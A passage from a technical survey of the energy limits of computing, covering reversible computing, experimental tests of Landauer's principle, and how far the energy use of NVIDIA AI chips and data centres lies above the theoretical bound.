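Suppose the one-millimetre wire charges and discharges once per operation, with each taking half of the cycle. Then a is 6.8 × 10^-23 joule-seconds. If the leakage is one nanowatt, the best frequency is about 3.8 million operations per second, and each operation produces 5.2 × 10^-16 joules of heat. That heat is still 180,000 times kT ln 2, though an ordinary circuit would waste about 160 times as much as the wire does. Reducing the leakage a hundredfold would make both the best frequency and the minimum energy ten times lower.

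The formula for a leaky memory cell had the same two terms plus a constant kT ln 2 for erasing the bit. Without that constant, the minimum depends only on a and b, and no known law sets a lower limit above zero on their product. Designers still cannot choose a and b independently, because transistors that leak less usually have a higher resistance when they are on.

The af term also applies beyond wires. Earley's *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* (2022) derives it for a general quantum model of a computer that exchanges heat with its surroundings, showing that the entropy created per operation is at least proportional to the speed. A fully isolated system can dissipate less heat. Earley cites work by Pidaparthi and Lent in which the heat fell exponentially as switching slowed down, but only in proportion to speed once the system could exchange heat with its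 surroundings.

### Costs outside the logic

After a reversible computation, the input and the answer still take up memory. Clearing them requires up to kT ln 2 of energy per bit. This energy depends on how much data there is, not on the number of steps in the computation.

The power supply also wastes energy. It has to change the voltage gradually and then take the energy back, often by passing it between the chip and a coil, as a pendulum exchanges potential and kinetic energy. Such a resonator loses a fraction 2π/Q of its stored energy in each cycle, where Q is its quality factor. An ordinary chip loses twice its stored energy per cycle. With a Q of 100, the supply loses 6%, so an adiabatic chip would use at least about a thirtieth of the energy of an ordinary one, even if its logic wasted no energy. Lloyd noted in 2000 that engineers had already built reversible circuits with considerably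 lower losses than conventional ones.

Errors are a more fundamental problem because they keep occurring as long as the machine runs. Retracing the computation cannot remove them, since the program and its input do not determine them. The heat from correcting them therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps.

For a computation of 10^24 steps at 300 K with one error per 10^15 steps, Reilly and Lloyd's entropy formula gives a minimum energy of 1.4 × 10^-10 joules. The machine could instead store the record of its errors, about six gigabytes, rather than erase it. If every step erased a random bit, the minimum would be 2,900 joules. Reversible computing can therefore reduce the theoretical minimum by a factor of 2 × 10^13 in this case, but not to zero.

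### How computing speed grows with size

A large reversible machine has another advantage, which Earley (2020) derives in *Engines of Parsimony* by comparing surface and volume. Heat can leave a machine only through its surface, so if cooling can remove at most a fixed power per square metre, the machine's total heat output must stay below a limit proportional to its surface area A.

In an irreversible machine, each operation releases at least a fixed amount of heat, so the total rate of operations is also proportional to A. Once the machine is large enough, extra parts in the interior have to sit idle.

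In a reversible machine, the heat per operation is proportional to speed, so a part running at speed v gives off heat at a rate proportional to v², and N parts give off heat at a rate proportional to Nv². If the maximum heat rate is proportional to the surface area A, the highest speed is proportional to √(A/N), and the total rate of operations, Nv, is proportional to √(AN). Since N is proportional to the volume V, the total rate of operations grows as √(AV).

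| Machine | Total rate grows as | Effect of ten times the radius |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | A, or R² | 100 times the rate |
| Reversible, above absolute zero | √(AV), or R^(5/2) | 316 times the rate |
| Reversible, at absolute zero | V, or R³ | 1,000 times the rate |

Each part of the larger reversible machine runs at only about a third of its former speed, so the gain depends on having work that many slow parts can share. The scaling law alone also does not determine how large a reversible machine must be to overtake an irreversible one, because that depends on how well engineers can build each kind.

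Reversible and irreversible machines perform equally well at the extremes of size. Below about a nanometre, the machine contains too little energy for heat to be the main limit. At astronomical sizes, the machine has to become less dense as it grows, or it would collapse into a black hole. The reversible rate then grows only as R^(3/2), and eventually as R, like the irreversible rate. Gravity also makes the machine appear slower from far away. On the verge of collapse, a solid sphere would appear to run at 17% of its normal speed and a thin shell at a third.

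The absolute-zero case in the table is unattainable because no machine can run free of outside disturbance. Earley quotes Bennett's calculation that, even if a billiard-ball computer had perfect balls, the changing gravity of turbulent gas in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomise their motion within a few hundred collisions.

Leakage would undo the advantage of reversible machines in large computers. If every part gives off some heat even when idle, the total heat grows with volume but can escape only through the surface, so the number of parts can grow only with the surface. Errors can have the same effect. Levitin and Toffoli assumed a fixed chance of error per step, which means a fixed minimum heat per step and hence a rate proportional to A. Earley's law holds only if errors per step become rarer as the machine slows down. Thermal disturbances might behave this way, but cosmic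 rays strike at a steady rate, so they cause more errors per step in a slower machine.

### Do fluctuations make every step dissipate?

According to Bennett, it is generally accepted that a suitable mechanism can carry out any logically reversible operation in a thermodynamically reversible way. Norton (2013) rejects this in *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation*, arguing that a process that creates no entropy is in balance at every stage, so nothing drives it forwards. A tiny push is enough to drive large objects, but heat constantly jostles a molecule-sized device and can throw it from any stage of the process to any other.

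Norton calculates how much entropy a step must create to overcome this. If the step creates entropy ΔS, the odds of finding the system in the final state rather than the initial one are e^(ΔS/k) to 1.

| Entropy created | Odds that the step is complete |
|---|---|
| k ln 2 | 2 to 1 |
| 3k | 20 to 1 |
| 25k | 7 × 10^10 to 1 |

Achieving even modest odds of 20 to 1 requires more than four times the entropy of the Landauer bound. Norton concludes that every step requires entropy in this way, whether or not it erases anything, so the minimum heat depends on the number of steps and not on which logical operations they perform. Cooling the machine does not reduce the entropy needed.

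His main example is a gas of one molecule that supports a piston in an upright cylinder. For slow compression, the piston's weight Mg must balance the pressure of the gas, which happens at a height of kT/Mg. But the piston's height also fluctuates by about kT/Mg, so the piston flies up and down through the whole volume of the gas instead of moving gently.

*Energy Requirement of Control* (2011) also argues that fluctuations prevent logically reversible operations from being physically reversible, and that any estimate of minimum energy must account for errors. Reliable operation does need energies of many kT, but, as in the double well, that energy need not become heat.

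The philosopher Wayne Myrvold's *Shakin' All Over* (2020) proves Landauer's principle with fluctuations included, and argues that a system can come arbitrarily close to thermodynamic reversibility. This seems to contradict Norton, but in a joint note, *On Norton's "…Shook…" and Myrvold's "Shakin'…"* (2023), Myrvold and Norton explain that their results are compatible. Myrvold counts only the entropy created in the memory device and its heat reservoir, while Norton also counts the entropy created by whatever moves the piston or changes the temperature.

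Norton's accounting is right for a complete computer, but it does not give a minimum for each logic gate, because his formula applies to the progress of the system as a whole. If one clock drives a billion gates together, creating 25k of entropy per tick makes the tick almost certain to complete, and that is only 2.5 × 10^-8 k per gate. Similarly, a piston that compressed a billion one-molecule gases at once would be a billion times heavier, and its height would fluctuate by only about 0.003%.

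A computer also doesn't have to complete each step before it begins the next. Earley describes a chemical computer driven by fuel molecules of two types. A collision with one type moves the computation forward a step, and a collision with the other moves it back. If 51% of the steps go forward and 49% go back, the computer makes one step of net progress for every 50 it takes. Each net step creates entropy of k ln(51/49), or 0.04k, about a seventeenth of k ln 2.

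The computer could even wander with no forward push until it reached a final state that was hard to leave. For a million-step program, 20-to-1 odds of finding it in that state require about 17k of entropy in total, since ln(20 × 10^6) is 16.8. This is slow, because a random walk needs about a trillion steps to get through the program. The program also has to be logically reversible, so that a backward step only undoes earlier work. Where two paths merge, a backward step could take the wrong one, and Bennett (1982) notes that the machine has to dissipate energy at each such point to prevent this.

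So Norton is right that progress always creates entropy, and his argument rules out a machine that drives each molecule-sized part separately while dissipating almost no energy, but not one whose parts share a clock or wander. A machine with wandering parts would be hard to build, though. *What would it take to build a thermodynamically reversible Universal Turing machine?* (2021) outlines a molecular design that could work in principle and finds that even a minimal version is intricate.

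### What "no minimum energy per step" means

DeBenedictis and colleagues write that reversible operations "theoretically do not require any minimum energy dissipation". For any amount of energy, however small, theory allows some machine to perform a reversible step that releases less heat, but this does not imply that any machine can compute with no heat at all. The one-millimetre wire with a nanowatt of leakage can do at most about 2 × 10^15 operations per joule, whatever its speed. To get ten times as many, engineers would have to make the product of a and b a hundred times smaller.

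The statement also applies only to the heat from a single step. A complete program may need several times as many steps in reversible form, and it still has to correct errors.

Finally, the statement does not imply that the computation can be fast. When resistance causes most of the heat, an operation must take ten times as long to use a tenth of the energy. Ten times as many chips can restore the original throughput at a tenth of the original power, but only if the work can run in parallel and leakage stays low.

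## Laboratory tests on single bits and quantum systems

Erasing one bit at room temperature releases about 3 × 10^-21 joules, far too little heat for a thermometer, and for half a century nobody tested Landauer's principle. Physicists eventually got round the problem by calculating the heat instead of measuring it. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, credit the method to the physicist Ken Sekimoto. Suppose a particle moves in an energy landscape U(x, t) that the experimenter controls. When the landscape rises under the particle, the experimenter does work on it. When the particle slides downhill, it heats its surroundings. The work in one erasure is therefore

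W = ∫ (∂U/∂t) dt,

taken along the particle's path. To calculate it, the experimenter only has to know the landscape and film the particle. Thermal motion makes the answer different every time, and some erasures take less than kT ln 2 or even return energy, so experimenters average over many runs.

### Beads in water

The first test appeared in 2012, and Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, later gave a fuller account of it. Their bit was a glass bead two micrometres across, in water at room temperature. A laser beam jumped between two points about a micrometre apart, 10,000 times a second, which created a well at each point. The erasure had three steps:

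1. Reduce the laser power over one second, which lowers the barrier from more than 8 kT to 2.2 kT.
2. Move the container faster and faster for 5 to 40 seconds, so that the water drags the bead towards the left well.
3. Stop the container and raise the barrier again over one second.

Multiplying the drag force by the bead's velocity gave the heat, which fell roughly as kT ln 2 + B/τ as the second step got longer. The value for an infinitely slow erasure was 0.72 kT, compared with a bound of 0.69 kT. Each measured average had an uncertainty of 0.15 kT.

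These erasures were incomplete. The bead finished in the correct well at most about 95% of the time, partly because it could slip back while the barrier rose. An erasure that succeeds with probability p has a lower minimum,

kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln (1 − p)],

which is 0.49 kT at 95%. To compare their results with the full bound, Bérut and colleagues averaged only the successful runs. Their theory gives a minimum of kT (ln 2 + ln p) for those runs, or 0.64 kT at 95%, so the selection makes little difference. They also did not measure the heat from changing the barrier, which their simulations put at about a tenth of the bound.

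Jun and colleagues achieved complete erasure with a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres across. Every 10 milliseconds, a computer found the particle in a camera image and applied a voltage that pushed it as a double well would. Because the wells existed only in software, the barrier could be 13 kT high, enough to prevent accidental crossings. The computer lowered the barrier, tilted the wells to the right, raised the barrier and removed the tilt. Cycles lasted 7 seconds or more, and extrapolating the work to very slow cycles gave 0.71 ± 0.03 kT.

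They then ran the same cycle without the tilt, so the particle ended up in either well at random, and the work extrapolated to only 0.05 kT. This control also destroyed the bit's old value, but the particle had two possible positions at the end, as it had at the start. The result confirms that the minimum heat comes from a net drop in the entropy of the data, not simply from losing the old value.

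### Magnets

Hard disks store bits in small magnets, so magnets are closer to practical memory than beads are. Hong, Lambson and colleagues used elliptical magnets less than 100 nanometres across in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014 preprint, published in 2016). Each magnet is stable pointing either way along its long axis. A magnetic field across that axis removes the barrier between the two directions, and a second field along the axis then turns the magnet to the direction that represents 1. Removing the first field and then the second completes the erasure.

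Hong and colleagues tracked the magnetisation by reflecting laser light off the sample. On a graph of magnetisation against field, a cycle traces a loop whose area is the work done by that field, so they combined the areas for the two fields to find the total work. A full sweep took 20 minutes. The laser spot covered about 10,000 magnets, so the result is an average per bit.

Five trials at 300 K gave 6.09 ± 1.43 zeptojoules (1 zeptojoule is 10^-21 joules), or 1.45 ± 0.35 kT. That is twice the bound, and the excess is slightly more than twice the quoted uncertainty. Hong and colleagues attribute the excess to magnets misaligned by about a degree. A second set of trials gave 1.0 ± 0.22 kT. Heating the sample from 300 K to 400 K should have raised the minimum by a third, but the scatter between runs hid any such increase. These results are weaker evidence for the exact value of kT ln 2 than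 those from the feedback trap. IEEE Spectrum's *zeptojoule nanomagnetic switch supports fundamental limit of computing* mentions other nanomagnet results, from a group in Perugia, that ranged from about 10 to 1,000 times the bound.

Gaudenzi, Burzurí and colleagues (2017), in *Quantum-enhanced Landauer erasure and storage*, the preprint of a 2018 paper, studied erasure in single molecules. Each molecule in their crystal contains eight iron ions that act together as one magnet, pointing up or down. At 1 K and with no field, a molecule takes about 71 seconds to lose its direction. The erasure uses the same sequence of fields, but here the field across the axis lets the magnet pass through the barrier by quantum tunnelling, which does not require the energy to climb over it.

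The loops gave a work of (1.18 ± 0.33) × 10^-23 joules per molecule, compared with a bound of 0.96 × 10^-23 joules at 1 K. One part of the measured work came from a different instrument at 2 K, because the first instrument could not detect the signal.

Gaudenzi and colleagues also describe the erasure as fast, giving a time of 196 nanoseconds. This is the molecules' expected response time in the strongest field, extrapolated from weaker fields, not the length of the measured cycle. They multiply this time by the work and compare the product with the quantum speed limit. But the work measures dissipated energy, while the limit depends on the energy present in the system, so the comparison does not show how close the device is to the limit.

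### Faster erasure

A bead in water moves slowly because the water resists its motion. Dago, Pereda and colleagues (2021), in *Information and thermodynamics*, replaced the bead with a cantilever, a tiny springboard that vibrates in air 1,270 times a second. A laser interferometer measures the cantilever's position, and a feedback circuit creates two wells by applying an electric force that depends on which side of the centre the cantilever is on. To erase the bit, the circuit slides the wells together until they merge, then blocks the right side and moves the remaining well back to the left.

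All 2,000 of the slowest runs ended in the correct well. Merging the wells took 0.702 ± 0.006 kT of work on average, and moving the single well back took no measurable work, within an error of 0.008 kT. The total work was within about 1% of the bound. An erasure lasting 100 milliseconds took 10% more work than the minimum, whereas earlier experiments had needed about 30 seconds to get close to it.

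At higher speeds the cantilever warms up. Dago and Bellon (2021), in *Dynamics of information erasure and extension of Landauer's bound to fast processes*, compare this to compressing a gas. At 295 K, with 5 milliseconds for each movement of the wells, their fit gives about 1.2 kT of work. Part of this work goes into overcoming drag, and the rest into compressing a warmer system.

The work needed for compression levels off at very high speeds. If the wells merge before any heat can escape, the product of the cantilever's temperature and the space available to it stays constant. Merging the wells halves the space, so the temperature doubles from T to 2T. An oscillator at temperature T has an average energy of kT, so its energy rises by kT, which is the work required. *Adiabatic computing for optimal thermodynamic efficiency of information processing* (2023) confirms this limit in theory and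 by experiment. In a memory with very little damping, fast erasure therefore takes only 44% more work than kT ln 2, plus the work done against any remaining drag. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026) examines the transition between the slow and fast limits, but its apparatus could not reach the fastest regime.

### A bit made from a superconducting vortex

A magnetic field can enter a superconductor as vortices, small whirlpools of current that each carry a fixed amount of magnetic flux. Defects hold a vortex in place, and sometimes two positions where it can sit are only a few nanometres apart. Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) used such pairs of positions as bits in a niobium film 55 nanometres thick, at 4.2 K. The Landauer bound at that temperature is 4.0 × 10^-23 joules.

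They pushed the vortex back and forth with an alternating current and followed it with a magnetic sensor on a tip 300 nanometres above the film. The work per cycle is

W = π F d cos θ,

where F is the maximum force, θ is the angle between the force and the motion, and d is the part of the movement that lags a quarter of a cycle behind the force. Movement in step with the force contributes nothing, because the vortex returns that energy within the cycle. Measuring heat directly was unrealistic. At 150,000 cycles a second, four times the bound per cycle comes to 2.4 × 10^-17 watts, about 1,700 times below the sensitivity of the best such thermometers.

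For one pair of resting places, the work per cycle was as low as four times the bound, or 1.6 × 10^-22 joules. An earlier experiment that moved a vortex 200 to 300 nanometres dissipated about 4 × 10^-19 joules. With a force of 10^-13 newtons, 1.6 × 10^-22 joules corresponds to a lagging movement of about half a nanometre, not far above the sensor's sensitivity of roughly 0.3 nanometres.

Each cycle of this kind drives the vortex across the barrier and back, making two crossings. An erasure, by contrast, averages half a crossing, because it needs one if the bit starts with the wrong value and none if it starts with the right one. When the drive is too fast for random hops to matter, a cycle should therefore take four times as much work as an erasure.

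At this pair of places, the vortex hops by itself about 7,000 times a second, so it can hold a bit for only about a tenth of a millisecond. To work as a memory, the vortex must be driven much faster than it hops, and the work at this pair rises about tenfold as the drive speeds up from 300 to 100,000 cycles a second. Dividing the measured minimum by four therefore does not show that the vortex reaches the Landauer bound.

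Fridman and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the heat released by erasure. Their model places the vortex in either well at random, tilts the wells over a quarter of a cycle and counts the energy lost in each hop as heat. Over 1,000 runs at 150,000 cycles a second, the heat averaged about five times the bound, or 2 × 10^-22 joules. The estimate is credible because the model matches the measured cycles well, but nobody has measured an erasure in this device.

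At slow speeds, the work per cycle fell below kT ln 2 because the vortex had time to become random again after each push and took back the entropy it had just given its surroundings. The control experiment with the untilted wells saved energy in the same way. When the simulation stopped at the end of the erasure, the work stayed above kT ln 2 at every speed.

Other pairs hold a bit much better. For one, the model predicts a hop about once in 12 days, which corresponds to a barrier of about 41 kT instead of 19 kT, but moving the vortex there also dissipates more energy. Fridman and colleagues estimate that a vortex memory could run at 250 million operations a second while dissipating about ten times the bound. This is an extrapolation, because their equipment reached only 150,000 operations a second. Cooling would multiply the energy by about 71 even with an ideal refrigerator, so an erasure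 at five times the bound would take at least 1.4 × 10^-20 joules in total.

### Operations that lose no information

In theory, there is no minimum heat for NOT or for copying onto a blank bit. Dago and Bellon (2023), in *Logical and thermodynamical reversibility*, tested NOT with a cantilever in a partial vacuum, where it loses little energy to the air. The circuit suddenly replaces the two wells with a single well in the middle. The cantilever swings to the far side like a pendulum, and when it comes to rest there after half a period, the circuit restores the two wells.

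Each flip takes 0.34 milliseconds. The circuit supplies 14 kT at the start, equal to the barrier height, and gets nearly all of it back at the end. The average work over 2,000 flips was 0.46 ± 0.04 kT, about a third below kT ln 2, and every flip succeeded. Air resistance causes the loss, which should equal π/Q times the barrier height, where Q is the cantilever's quality factor. For a Q of 100 this is 0.44 kT, and a tenfold higher Q would reduce it to 0.044 kT.

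The cantilever can do this because its velocity as it passes through the middle preserves information about which side it started from. A bead in water could not, because it would also have to pass through the middle, and nothing about it there would show where it had come from.

Dago and Bellon also cite a 2012 experiment in which Orlov and colleagues copied a bit in an electrical circuit and dissipated less than 0.01 kT. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* describes what appears to be the same test. The bit had an energy of 30 kT, and when the operation was irreversible, the circuit dissipated far more than kT ln 2. If the formula for gradual charging applies, the circuit must charge over about 6,000 times its RC time constant to lose 0.01 kT from a 30 kT signal.

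These results contradict von Neumann's old rule of kT per operation. In 2016, Miquel López-Suárez, Igor Neri and Luca Gammaitoni made the more controversial claim that an OR gate built from a cantilever ran on less than kT ln 2. OR loses as much information as AND, so its minimum for random inputs should be 0.82 kT if the gate erases them. But the inputs were voltages applied from outside, and moving the cantilever did not erase them, so the experiment does not violate the bound. Also in 2016, Neri and López-Suárez reset a bit in a micromechanical device and found heat close to the expected limit (*Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature*).

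### Quantum speed limits

To test the speed bounds, experimenters must track a system's quantum state as it changes. In *Observing crossover between quantum speed limits* (2021), Ness and colleagues used a single trapped atom. The atom has many energy levels, so this is a stronger test than one on a qubit, which has only two. They used an interferometer, which makes two parts of the atom's wave interfere, to measure how much the state still overlapped with its starting state.

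The Mandelstam–Tamm bound, which depends on the energy spread, is always the stricter one at first. In some of the measurements it remained stricter throughout. In others, the Margolus–Levitin bound became the stricter one later, which happens, as theory predicts, when the average energy above the lowest level is smaller than the spread. The atom never changed faster than the stricter bound allowed.

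*Quantum highway* (2024) extended such tests to superconducting circuits, including a superposition of six qubits. *Demonstration of quantum brachistochrones between distant states of an atom* (2020) studied how fast an atom can be moved without disturbing its quantum state. The Mandelstam–Tamm bound gives a good estimate of the shortest time for a single qubit, but not for moving an atom between distant states.

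The speed bounds are theorems, so these experiments mainly check that real systems meet the theorems' premises. They measure changes of state rather than program steps, so they have no bearing on Jordan's machine, which completes many gates while its state changes only a few times.

### From one bit to a processor

The erasure tests agree across very different materials, and the most precise ones come within a few per cent of kT ln 2. They show that engineers could in principle approach this bound and that no larger minimum applies to the bit itself. Tests on a handful of devices cannot show that every possible machine obeys the bound, so that claim rests on the proofs.

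| Bit | Time for one erasure | Energy per erasure | Equipment left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass bead | 7 to 42 s | 0.72 kT, extrapolated | Laser, camera, moving stage |
| Particle in feedback trap | 7 s or more | 0.71 kT, extrapolated | Camera, computer, light source |
| Nanomagnets | About 20 minutes | 1.0 to 1.45 kT | Electromagnet |
| Molecular magnets | Not reported | 0.86 kT | Magnets, refrigerator |
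| Cantilever | 0.1 s | 0.76 kT | Interferometer, feedback circuit |
| Vortex | 1.7 microseconds | 3.5 kT, simulated | Current supply, refrigerator |

These numbers are a poor guide to a processor's energy use, mainly because they exclude what is listed in the last column. In the feedback trap, a 5-milliwatt laser lights the particle. During a 15-second cycle it emits 0.075 joules, about 10^19 times the work done on the particle. Excluding this energy is right for a test of Landauer's principle, but a working computer has to power whatever moves its bits. The exclusion also means that the tests cannot settle Norton's objection, which concerns the entropy that this equipment creates.

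Speed is another obstacle. An H100's clock ticks 180 million times in the 0.1 seconds that a cantilever takes to erase one bit, so matching a single bit that the chip erases at every tick would take 180 million cantilevers. The bit in all of these experiments also does not drive another gate, send its value along a wire or stay synchronized with billions of other bits, all of which take energy in a chip.

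## Measurements of working chips and their distance from the limits

Published estimates of how far working chips are from the Landauer bound range from a hundredfold to more than a billionfold. DeBenedictis and colleagues wrote in 2016 that computers used 100 to 10,000 times the minimum of about kT per operation. In *Photons = Tokens*, Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) estimated a gap of about 5 × 10^19 for a language model generating one token, or word fragment. The estimates differ mostly because they count different things as one operation.

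### One chip, several gaps

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Dividing this among its 80 billion transistors and 1.83 billion clock ticks a second gives 4.8 × 10^-18 joules per transistor per tick, about 1,700 times kT ln 2 at 300 K. A similar calculation in *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), for an ordinary processor with 4.3 billion transistors, gives a gap of about three orders of magnitude. Both calculations assume that every transistor erases a bit at every tick, which understates the gap. If only a tenth of the transistors switch in each tick, the H100 uses about 17,000 times kT ln 2 per switch.

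At its peak rate, the same chip does 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit FLOP per joule. Each FLOP takes 7.1 × 10^-13 joules, about 2.5 × 10^8 times the Landauer bound for one bit. This gap is 148,000 times as large as the first because the chip has 148,000 transistors for every FLOP it completes in a tick.

A FLOP can lose more than one bit, though, so its minimum energy can be higher than the one-bit bound. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) estimates that arithmetic on N-bit numbers loses between N and N log N bits. For 16-bit numbers, that is 16 to 64 bits (using log base 2), which shrinks the H100's gap to a factor of between 4 million and 15 million. A reversible circuit that kept its inputs would lose no bits, so this minimum depends on the circuit's design.

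The hundredfold figure is hard to match to a real chip. A hundred kT is 4 × 10^-19 joules, less than a tenth of what the H100 uses per transistor per clock cycle. But it falls within the range of 3 × 10^-20 to 6 × 10^-19 joules that Ho and colleagues cite from earlier studies of the minimum energy needed to switch a conventional transistor.

The table below puts the main figures on one scale. Its values for addition and for reading memory come from *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026) and are for the 7-nanometre generation of chips. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that sit next to the processor, and DDR is a computer's ordinary memory.

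| One operation | Energy | Multiple of kT ln 2 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transistor for one tick, H100 average | 4.8 × 10^-18 J | 1,700 | H100 specifications |
| One transistor switch | 10^-17 J | 3,500 | *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* |
| One logic operation, 5-nanometre transistor | 10^-16 J | 35,000 | Reilly and Lloyd |
| Adding 8-bit whole numbers | 7 × 10^-15 J | 2.4 million | *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* |
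| One 16-bit FLOP, arithmetic circuits only | 1.5 × 10^-13 J | 52 million | Ho and colleagues |
| One 16-bit FLOP, whole H100 at its peak rate | 7.1 × 10^-13 J | 250 million | H100 specifications |
| Reading 64 bits from memory on the chip | 7.5 × 10^-12 J | 2.6 billion | *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* |
| Reading 64 bits from HBM | 3.5 × 10^-10 J | 120 billion | *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* |
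| Reading 64 bits from DDR | 1.3 × 10^-9 J | 450 billion | *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* |
| Generating one token | 1.8 J | 6 × 10^20 | Litowitz and colleagues |

Litowitz and colleagues give a lower ratio than the one in the last row because they compare the 1.8 joules with the heat from erasing 12 bits, their working estimate of the information in a token. But generating a token takes about a trillion FLOP, so their ratio mostly reflects the size of the model. The energy per FLOP is about 600 million times kT ln 2, not far from the H100's figure.

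### Moving data

By the figures in the table, reading a bit from HBM takes about 6,300 times as much energy as adding a bit, partly because of the distance the bit has to travel. *RPU* (2026) estimates that moving a bit through a memory chip takes 0.2 picojoules (0.2 × 10^-12 joules) per millimetre.

The energy needed for arithmetic has also fallen much faster than the energy needed to read memory. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) compares two generations of chips. At 45 nanometres, reading 64 bits from outside the chip took as much energy as 325 to 650 of the most energy-intensive floating-point operations. At 7 nanometres, a 32-bit floating-point operation takes only 1.31 picojoules, but reading 64 bits from DDR5 memory still takes about 1,300 picojoules, as much as nearly 1,000 operations.

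How much this matters depends on how often a program reuses each number it reads. An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory, so to reach its peak rate it has to do about 590 operations with every 16-bit number it reads. Multiplying large matrices allows that much reuse, but a language model writing a reply for a single user reads each weight (a number learned in training) once per token and uses it for only one multiplication and one addition.

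*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) calculates that an H100 uses 26.1 picojoules per bit when it draws full power and reads memory at full speed. At that rate, the single-user model uses about 2 × 10^-10 joules per FLOP, which is about 300 times the chip's best figure and 70 billion times kT ln 2. Serving many users at once reduces the energy per FLOP because one pass through the weights can contribute to many replies.

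Attempts to bring chips closer to the limits have had mixed results. UPMEM puts small processors inside memory chips and reported a twentyfold gain in efficiency for some operations. According to *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, independent tests found energy savings of 11 to 20% on some database tasks and a 58% increase on others. *RPU* proposes a smaller type of HBM that would use 1.45 picojoules per bit, compared with 3.44 for the current HBM3e, but would cost 1.8 times as much per gigabyte. The 1.45 figure comes from a model, not a working device.

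### Blackwell and Rubin

NVIDIA has followed the H100 with two generations of chips, Blackwell and Rubin. Comparing rates on their specification sheets requires checking whether each rate is dense or sparse. A dense rate counts only the operations the chip performs, while a sparse rate also counts operations it skips because some of the numbers are zero or close to it. Sparse rates are often twice as high.

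Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, for example, lists 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit FLOP per second for Blackwell and 5 × 10^15 for its successor, Blackwell Ultra. The rate appears to double because the two figures are counted differently. The vendor SuperX's specification sheet, *NVIDIA GB300*, marks the second figure as sparse, so Blackwell Ultra's dense rate is probably 2.5 × 10^15.

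Rubin's power is also uncertain. In its June 2026 data sheet, NVIDIA assumes 1,800 watts per chip when comparing a four-chip system with older hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives 2,300 watts. The table below shows both. For the other chips, it shows the maximum power NVIDIA lists in a comparison of its chips. The last row uses NVIDIA's figures for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips.

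| Hardware | Power | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, chip | 700 W | 1.4 | 2.9 | none |
| Blackwell, chip | 1,200 W | 1.9 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Blackwell Ultra, chip | 1,400 W | 1.8 | 3.6 | 11 |
| Rubin, chip at the lower power | 1,800 W | 2.2 | 9.7 | 19 |
| Rubin, chip at the higher power | 2,300 W | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15 |
| Rubin, whole data centre | 100 MW | 1.6 | 7.0 | 14 |

The last three columns give trillions of dense FLOP per joule at the peak rate. A Rubin chip uses between 160 million and 200 million times kT ln 2 per FLOP for 16-bit arithmetic, and about 20 million times kT ln 2 for 4-bit arithmetic.

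Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading AI chips doubled about every two years, compared with every 2.7 years in the figure Ho and colleagues cite for graphics processors doing 32-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's 2026 overview, *AI energy use*, repeats the figure of roughly 40% a year.

On that trend, efficiency would rise by a factor of about 3.8 over the four years between the H100 and Rubin. At 16 bits it rose by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.6. Epoch AI's 2024 page already listed a Meta chip at 2.1 × 10^12 16-bit FLOP per joule, about as good as Rubin. Nearly all the recent progress has come from lower precision. Efficiency rose five- to sevenfold from the H100's 8-bit rate to Rubin's 4-bit rate, but this counts as keeping up with the trend only if 4-bit arithmetic is good enough for the task.

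NVIDIA's preferred measure is tokens per megawatt, which improves much faster than FLOP per joule. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* claims gains of up to 50 times from the H100's generation to Blackwell Ultra on one language model, and up to 10 times from Blackwell to Rubin on another. Dense 4-bit FLOP per joule only about doubled from Blackwell to Rubin, so the rest of that gain has to come from elsewhere, such as faster memory, better links between chips and improved software. Tokens per megawatt is useful to someone selling tokens, but it is a poor measure of a chip's distance from a physical limit, because new software can raise it on the same chip.

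### What training runs achieve

These figures all assume that the chip runs at its peak rate, which long training runs do not sustain. Litowitz and colleagues cite 45 to 55% as the share of the peak rate that goes into a model's arithmetic. They also cite work in which some part of a 3,000-chip cluster failed about every ten hours. Saving progress, restarting and redoing lost work added about 30% to the training time.

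The chips are also not the only equipment that uses power. According to Epoch AI's overview, they account for about 40% of the power in AI data centres, with the remainder going to things like other processors, networking and cooling. A rough calculation for the H100 shows how these losses add up:

| What the figure includes | 16-bit FLOP per joule | Multiple of kT ln 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip at its peak rate | 1.4 × 10^12 | 250 million |
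| Chip at half its peak rate | 7 × 10^11 | 490 million |
| Whole data centre | 2.8 × 10^11 | 1.2 billion |
| Whole data centre, with time lost to failures | 2.2 × 10^11 | 1.6 billion |

An H100 can be 250 million or more than a billion times above the bound per FLOP, depending on where one draws the boundary. The lower rows probably overstate the gap, since a chip working at half its peak rate may draw less than 700 watts.

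NVIDIA's figures for the Rubin data centre have the opposite problem, because they come from multiplying one chip's peak rate by 40,000. NVIDIA expects cooling and other overheads to add about 10% to the power of the computing equipment. If the 100 megawatts include these overheads, about 2,270 watts remain for each chip and its share of the other processors and the network. That is slightly less than the 2,300 watts Tom's Hardware reports for the chip alone. NVIDIA plans to run the chips at their most efficient setting instead of at full power, but it seems unlikely that all 40,000 could then sustain their peak rate. NVIDIA has also used this facility to advertise Rubin in zettaflops (10^21 FLOP per second), but ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) notes that those numbers describe the data centre and not a single chip.

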